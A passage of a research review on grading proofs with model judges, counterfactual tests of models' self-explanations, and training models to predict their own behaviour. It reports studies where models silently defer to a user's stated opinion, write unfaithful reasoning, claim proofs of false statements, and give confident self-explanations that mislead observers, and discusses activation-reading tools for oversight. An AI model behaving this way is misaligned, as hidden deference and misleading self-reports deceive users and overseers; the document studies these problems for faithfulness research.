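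Judges often accept flawed proofs when they have no reference solution. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 888 expert-annotated proofs of university-level problems. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 was more balanced, accepting 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejecting 73.3% of the invalid ones. The test overstates how often judges fail on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which an earlier judge had given inconsistent verdicts.

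As with prose, such errors shrink the measured effect of an edit. With Opus 4.8's error rates, if the share of correct proofs fell from 80% to 30%, the measured drop would be only 17 points.

Kong and colleagues also checked whether the judges gave good reasons. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when its reasons also had to match the experts' analysis. So in about a quarter of its correct rejections, it misidentified the flaw or explained it incompletely. Such a judge could not reliably test the claim that a proof would fail at a particular step.

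Asking for the first error doesn't fully solve this. One prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells the judge to stop at the first incorrect or unjustified step. But Kong and colleagues found that language models' proofs often contain minor slips before the serious mistake. Their experts therefore marked errors throughout each proof and separated fatal errors from those a small correction would fix.

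Specialised judges may help. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) found that a single general judge agreed poorly with people, while five judges with separate tasks reached an overall F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. This evidence covers only one kind of problem and 80 examples, which the researchers also used to develop the judges. Human graders usually find the verdict clear. Those who labelled *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of proofs by language models, marked fewer than 3% of them as uncertain.

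### A research result that a computer has checked

Formal proofs don't rely on unreliable judges, and they now reach research level. In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the paper is five pages long and that its proof passed a machine check.

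The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which extend the lengths and angles of ordinary space to infinitely many dimensions. An operator moves the points of such a space linearly, and a subspace is invariant if the operator keeps all of the subspace's points inside it. Claude constructed an operator whose only closed invariant subspaces are the point zero and the whole space. The operator acts on a separable Hilbert space, meaning that some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point in the space.

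Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the Lean proof, which passed three separate checkers. When the auditors removed the word "closed" from the statement, Lean rejected the proof. This confirms that the proof does not carry over to the altered statement, but it does not show that the altered statement is false, so the auditors wrote a separate formal proof that it is false.

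For any nonzero vector v, the finite linear combinations of v, Tv, T²v and so on form a subspace that T maps into itself. This subspace has at most countably many dimensions in the algebraic sense, while a complete infinite-dimensional space has uncountably many, so the subspace cannot be the whole space. For Claude's operator, however, the subspace contains points arbitrarily close to every point of the space, so it is not closed. The word "separable" matters too, because every bounded operator on a non-separable Hilbert space has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace, according to Google DeepMind's formal statements of the problem.

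We can therefore check how the theorem and its proof each depend on the word "closed", even at the frontier of mathematics. But neither check shows what Claude would have done if the question had omitted the word. Claude might have noticed the simple argument above, tried to build an operator anyway, or assumed that the user meant closed subspaces. The formal proof doesn't record the search that led to it.

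Models do sometimes describe that search. Anthropic published Claude's explanation of how it had found a lower bound related to the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Testing such an explanation by repeated runs would take a great deal of computation. The work took two sessions and 31 million output tokens, so 30 runs of the original question and 30 of an edited one would take nearly 1.9 billion tokens. The model might also fail to find the result again, leaving nothing to compare.

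Models also still cannot formally prove many theorems. Dekoninck and colleagues tested models on 53 recent research results that a reviewer had judged reasonable to formalise. They report that Claude Opus 5.5 produced a valid Lean proof for 47.2% of them, the highest score among the general-purpose models in their main comparison.

### A feasible test of counterfactuals for proofs

There appears to be no published study in which a model explains its own proof by writing an altered theorem and testers then give the model that theorem to see whether the proof changes as predicted. The closest work, by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, uses word problems with whole-number answers. However, most of what a study of proofs would need already exists.

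A tester could take 200 theorems and drop one hypothesis from each, choosing them so that 100 of the altered versions have a formally verified counterexample and the other 100 have a formal proof. The target model would first prove each original theorem. It would then predict how often, if given the altered version in a fresh conversation, it would claim a proof, report that the statement is false, restore the hypothesis without saying so, or admit that it has no proof.

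The tester would then run each theorem 30 times in its original form, 30 times without the hypothesis, and 30 times reworded with the hypothesis kept. That makes 18,000 responses. Generating them would cost about $19,000 at the average of $1.07 per problem that Dekoninck and colleagues report for GPT-6.1 Sol on research-level tasks. Judging them would cost about $29 at the price Grayzel paid for GPT-OSS-120B.

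As with numerical answers, the predictions should have to beat a rule based only on the mathematics, which is that the model proves true theorems and reports false ones as false. Suppose a model "proves" one of the false theorems in 40% of its runs. The rule predicts 0%, so a prediction of about 40% reflects information about the model that isn't in the mathematics. For a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which did not claim false proofs, the tester could check whether it predicts when it will identify a statement as false and when it will only say that it failed to find a proof.

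A second part could test edits that the model writes itself to change its method of proof. Suppose the model proved the maximum theorem with a subsequence and says it would have used open covers, another standard technique, if the theorem had been about closed bounded sets in n dimensions. Both methods work for both versions, so the mathematics would not require a switch. To measure switching, the tester could use the procedure from *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), in which a judge model summarises each correct proof and groups the proofs by technique. The edit would be valid if the model used open covers much more often for the edited theorem than for reworded versions of the original.

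The theorems would need several natural proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that, in a logical system with very few rules, different models converged on essentially the same proofs, so a counterfactual about method would have little to explain. People would also have to check a sample of the groupings, because a judge could mistake a reworded subsequence argument for a new technique.

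## Training models to predict and explain their own behaviour

Mayne and colleagues noted in 2025 that ordinary training never rewards a language model for predicting its own answers in a separate conversation. According to *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a model's explanations may often be unfaithful because this training rewards accurate statements about external facts but not about the model itself.

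The obvious remedy is to run the edited prompt and train on the outcome. In supervised training, the model sees the question about its behaviour together with the measured answer and learns to reproduce it. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own prediction first and gets a reward that depends on the result. If it predicts that a behaviour will appear in a share p of its answers to the edited prompt, and the measured share is y, the reward in the oversight study is

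1 − (p − y)².

If the measured rate is 20%, a prediction of 30% scores 0.99 and a prediction of 100% scores 0.36. The model therefore scores best by giving its honest estimate of the rate, even when the behaviour varies from run to run.

Supervised training works to some extent for very short answers. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained several models on 30,000 questions about their own outputs. For example, a model that completes "Early in 1931, the" with "Kingdom of Nejd" has to say, in a separate conversation, that the second character of its output would be "i". The researchers asked for a property of the output because a model asked for the whole output could simply complete the sentence.

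Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompt from 32.6% to 49.4%. The trained GPT-4o still had trouble predicting some properties of its output, such as the third word. Models also struggled to predict anything that depended on a long output, such as a story.

### Rewarding reasoning that reveals a cue

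Most training of this kind uses hint tests. A tester puts a cue in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion that the answer is B, and then removes it to see whether the answer changes. This shows clearly what influenced the answer, but it only covers causes that the tester planted.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses such cues to train the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A second model, the simulator, reads this reasoning and predicts the first model's answer to the prompt without the cue. If the simulator is wrong, the first model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning so that the simulator predicts correctly. The researchers then train the first model towards the successful version and away from the original.

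In one case, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and the user adds that they think it wasn't. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answers no, but without the user's opinion it answers yes. Training makes this deference visible in the model's reasoning but does not remove it. Before training, the reasoning mentioned the user's opinion but justified the answer by calling the act minor. After training, the model still answers no, but its reasoning includes an argument that the act was inconsiderate, followed by a statement that it will adjust the answer to match the user's view.

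Hase and Potts report a gain of 35 points on cues but only 2 on general questions, for which another model wrote the counterfactuals, for example by changing "most" to "least". The two gains are on different scales, because general questions are scored by accuracy and cues by the geometric mean of the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator recognises and the share of other answers that it correctly identifies as not cue-driven.

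The geometric mean can rise much faster than accuracy. Suppose a cue drives 20 of 100 answers, and a simulator with no false positives improves from detecting 4 of them to detecting 16. Its accuracy rises from 84% to 96%, while its geometric mean rises from 45% to 89%. The drop from 35 to 2 therefore exaggerates the contrast, which is probably still large.

Even the 2-point improvement doesn't come entirely from better reasoning. On two of the four datasets, the simulator improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict, whether or not the simulator read the reasoning. General counterfactuals brought no improvement on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

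The training carried over to cues that the model had not seen, provided they favoured an answer. For cues that counted against one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect, the score of Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between cues and general counterfactuals. All the answers in these experiments are single tokens such as "A" or "yes", so the only free text is the reasoning.

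### Explaining a model that training has changed

Labels from rerun prompts describe the model as it was before training, but training on them changes the model. The trained model could therefore give explanations that are accurate for its earlier version rather than its current one.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained to explain its behaviour describes how it behaved before or after that training. They trained Qwen3-8B to state whether its answer would change without a cue, and to what. A penalty kept its other behaviour close to the original, though some of it still shifted. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases for exam questions with a hint, 82% for moral judgments of online posts, and 63% for refusals. Only the refusals involved freely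 written responses, which a judge model classified as refusing or complying.

Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better. The researchers also replaced all the explanation labels with labels from a Llama model, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. The trained Qwen model's accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%, but it still described itself better than it described Llama.

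This is probably because the model can work out much of the explanation by answering the question again. It can find what it would choose without the hint by answering as if the hint weren't there. If its choice has changed since the labels were collected, its explanation will change too. This account fits an experiment in which Guo and colleagues copied the model's internal activity from one prompt into another at many positions. Copies that changed the answer tended to change the explanation in the same direction (correlation 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty).

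The effect also extends to new behaviour. The researchers trained a model to answer nonsense questions without giving it any explanations for them. The model could then correctly state how removing a hint would change its answers to those questions 90.5% of the time. A model that had never seen the nonsense questions did no better than chance. That comparison doesn't show that the trained model had special access to itself, because a different model trained on the same answers might have done equally well.

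Each model in this study was trained and tested on a single kind of cue. It is also much easier for a model to work out what it would have answered when the answer is one letter rather than an essay.

### Yes/no predictions about free text

The CHIVE pipeline, which investigates surprising behaviour in real conversations, provides a broader source of training data. Karvonen and colleagues turn its claims about which edits change a behaviour into yes/no questions, and ask the target model each question after one of its own answers. Those answers are free text, but the model predicts the effect of an edit with a single word.

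They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Claude Opus 4.6 had run the investigations of Qwen3-8B, at a cost of about $26,000, so some of Qwen3-8B's improvement might have come from learning to imitate Opus. Qwen3.5-397B, which investigated itself, also improved.

The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take one claim that is true and one that is false, both at random. AUROC is the chance that the predictor gives the true claim the higher score, with ties counting half:

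AUROC = P(s_true > s_false) + ½ · P(s_true = s_false).

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a predictor that nearly always answers "no" can still have a high AUROC if it assigns "no" a slightly lower probability when the claim is true.

Both trained models improved substantially on new investigations and came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without training on the target model. When Karvonen and colleagues restored the claims their quality filters had removed, the trained models slightly outperformed Opus, by 0.015 and 0.033. Most of that lead came from claims with vague causes, which give a reader less information.

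The models also got better at hint tests, which were not part of the training. The table shows how often each model answered that removing the cue would change its answer.

| Model and test | Before training, cue made no difference | Before training, cue decided the answer | After training, cue made no difference | After training, cue decided the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's moral opinion | 100% | 100% | 9% | 82% |
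| Qwen3-8B, exam questions | 99% | 99% | 53% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's moral opinion | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam questions | 1% | 19% | 1% | 45% |

The smaller model went from always answering "yes" to distinguishing the cases, most clearly for moral opinions. The larger one still answered "yes" too rarely, so its accuracy remained well below what was possible given its AUROC. The exam results also partly measure subject knowledge. The model's answer was more likely to be correct when the cue made no difference, so a predictor able to answer the exam questions correctly could often guess which cases those were.

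This is the strongest evidence so far that training on many ordinary cases improves self-prediction beyond those cases. Karvonen and colleagues point out, however, that a user with access to the model could get the same information by running the edit. The yes/no question also names the possible cause, and a user who asks why a model did something usually doesn't know which cause to name.

### Open-ended explanations that mislead good predictors

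Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained the models to write explanations, using data from the same investigations. Each training example is a report that describes the behaviour, lists its causes with the supporting experiments, and lists the hypotheses that failed.

The report on `randomNum` shows how much a good explanation can contain. Gemma's description was correct 83% of the time when only `max` was replaced with a neutral name, and 93% of the time when only `min` was, so the error depends mainly on the two names appearing together. A comment explaining what each parameter does had surprisingly little effect, reducing the error rate from about 87% to 73%. Someone could check each of these statements by making the edit and running the model again.

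Models trained to write such reports did not reliably write true ones. On the hint tests, the larger model got better at attributing its answers to the cue only when the cue mattered, and its accuracy rose from 59% to 68%, slightly above Opus's 64%. The smaller model learned to attribute its answers to the cue whether or not it mattered. It attributed its moral judgments to the user's opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had decided the answer and 82% of cases where the opinion had made no difference.

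The researchers also gave the explanations to five other models and asked them to predict the effects of edits. Before training, the explanations made no difference. After training, they helped the weaker predictors and harmed the stronger ones. The explanations confidently described specific edits and their effects but were often wrong, and the stronger predictors did better with the conversation alone.

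This looks quite different from the benefit that Mayne and colleagues found in 2026, but the tasks differ a great deal. Their models explained choices between two options in tables of records, while CHIVE selects surprising behaviour. A model's ordinary reasons may well be a fair guide to its ordinary decisions but fail to explain its odd mistakes.

Karvonen and colleagues think their tests may understate what the models learned, because the reports came from long conversations with several possible causes, while the hint prompts are short. When they considered only investigations with a single clear trigger, the trained models mentioned it more often. They treat that result as preliminary because the same pipeline produced the training data and the test.

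### Reading the model's activations

If a model's own explanations are unreliable, a tester might look inside the model instead. Karvonen and colleagues asked Opus 4.8 to predict whether an edit would change Gemma-3-27B's behaviour. They gave it three tools for reading activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features.

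| Predictor's information | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped, and the same was true with Qwen3-8B as the target model and with GPT-5.5 as the predictor. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder, falling from 0.793 to 0.654.

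The tools did change individual predictions, sometimes for the better. In one case that Opus got wrong, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Changing that default removed the behaviour. But the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, and Opus wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen a famous name and that the default didn't matter.

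The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Among 479 claims where the edit mattered, the descriptions that Opus read stated the causal link for only three. In earlier tests, these tools worked on models that researchers had given a hidden quirk. Such a quirk can show up as a concept that is nowhere in the prompt, whereas here the cause was an ordinary part of the prompt. The result covers only tools that read activations without changing them. The researchers did not let the predictor alter the activations or the prompt, because that would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

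### Whether models know something that outsiders cannot learn

A model could predict its own behaviour well only because it was trained on many examples of that behaviour. In that case, another model could learn just as much from the same examples. A model has *privileged access* if it has information about itself that a second model trained on those examples lacks.

Binder and colleagues introduced the standard test. They trained two models on the same facts about the first model's behaviour, then compared how well each predicted the first model's behaviour in new cases. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own short outputs 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model.

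Later studies disagree about whether this advantage is general.

| Study | Task | Outsider | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Predict a property of a very short output | GPT-4o, trained on the same facts | Own model 17 points better |
| Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* | Describe internal features; predict the effect of removing a hint | Other models, trained on the same data | Own model generally better |
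| Karvonen and colleagues | Predict, yes or no, whether an edit changes a free-text answer | Another 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the same data | No difference |
| Mayne and colleagues | Explain a choice between two options in free text | Untrained models from other families | Own explanations 1.7 to 4.3 points better |
| *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* | Answer fixed-choice questions about a response | Two larger models, trained on the same data | AUROC 0.907 against 0.684 and 0.647 |

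Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations have a small advantage over another model's in helping observers predict its answers. When they replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, the normalized simulatability gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. Observers already predicted over 70% of answers correctly without an explanation, so the difference amounts to roughly one extra correct prediction in a hundred.

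The outsiders in that study had also never been trained on the target model's behaviour, so the test is weaker than Binder's. A model that explains its answer draws on the same general assumptions about heart disease or income that produced the answer. Its reasons could therefore match slightly better than an outsider's, even if it has no access to how it reached this particular answer.

The oversight study reports a much larger gap. It trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about itself in a role called the observer, separate from the role that talks to the user. Two of its five tests ask about a changed prompt. In one example, the model estimates that all the world's giraffes have 175.5 million black spots in total. The observer has to predict what would happen if the user added that a higher estimate would send money to a bad cause. With that addition, the model's estimates shift downward.

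The gap is hard to interpret because both comparison models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, scored well below GLM-5.3, another outside model. GLM-5.3 reached 0.828 by reading the conversations, without any training on Qwen's behaviour. The comparison models learned so little from the training data that they are a poor measure of how much an outside model could learn from it. An appendix gives Inkling-Small's best average as 0.663 instead of 0.684, but this barely affects the gap.

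A separate test in the same study is closer to plain self-prediction. The predictor sees only a user's prompt and answers multiple-choice questions about the response Qwen will write, such as how it will begin or which example it will name. The trained observer was right 63% of the time and the trained outsider 43%. But before this training, Qwen already scored 58% when asked in its usual role, compared with 48% for GLM-5.3. Most of the observer's lead over GLM-5.3 therefore existed before the training. An activation oracle did best, at 71%. It had been trained to predict behaviour, which may be why it succeeded here while the tools in the CHIVE experiment did not help to identify causes.

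### What could explain the disagreement

Model size can't explain the difference between the studies, because Karvonen and colleagues used Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the same two models in which Li and colleagues had found privileged access in a hint test. The amount of training data doesn't clearly explain it either. Each model in the CHIVE comparison learned from about 24,000 examples, compared with 30,000 in Binder's study.

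The variety of the data may matter more. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model has to learn how the target generally behaves before it can pick up any private signal. This first stage is quick when there is only one kind of hint, but with thousands of different behaviours, both models may still have been in it when training ended. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that privileged access may be fragile, noting that Binder and colleagues found none in a hint test with GPT-4o and Llama 70B.

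Some of the advantage that Li and colleagues report may also come from compatible activations. In their main experiment, the explaining model receives a piece of the internal activity of a target model, Llama 3.1 8B, and describes what it represents. Llama 3 8B, a close relative, did about as well as the target itself. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64 out of 100, against 76 for the target, but reached 74 after the researchers trained a translation between the two models' activations. A model's advantage at reading its own activations doesn't mean that it can explain its answers better when asked about them in words.

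The similarity of the two models matters for predictions about outputs as well, since a model that resembles the target can predict the target's outputs from its own. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controls for how similar the two models' internal predictions are, and reaches the negative conclusion in its title. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites another negative result, in which models predicted their own sampling temperature no better than they predicted that of other models.

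The length of the answer probably matters too. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might predict itself by *self-simulation*, computing its answer internally and then reading off the property in question. That is feasible for the second character of a completion, and perhaps for the opening words of a reply. It is much harder when the property depends on hundreds of words the model hasn't written yet, and harder still when the model must predict how often the property would appear in 30 such answers. This would explain why the clearest advantages concern short outputs and why CHIVE finds none. It doesn't explain why some hint tests find an advantage and others don't, since their answers are usually short.

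Privileged access may also add little on CHIVE's questions. The models trained on their own behaviour and those trained on each other's all scored close to Opus, which had only read the conversation. If the conversation contains most of the information useful for predicting an edit's effect, any benefit from privileged access would hardly show in the scores. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the highest achievable score is unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

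A more decisive experiment would keep the models and the amount of training fixed and vary only the length of the answers, from one word to several pages. The advantage should shrink as the answers get longer if it comes from self-simulation. The same design would work for mathematics, with answers ranging from final numbers to full proofs. None of these studies trained a model to predict its own proofs.
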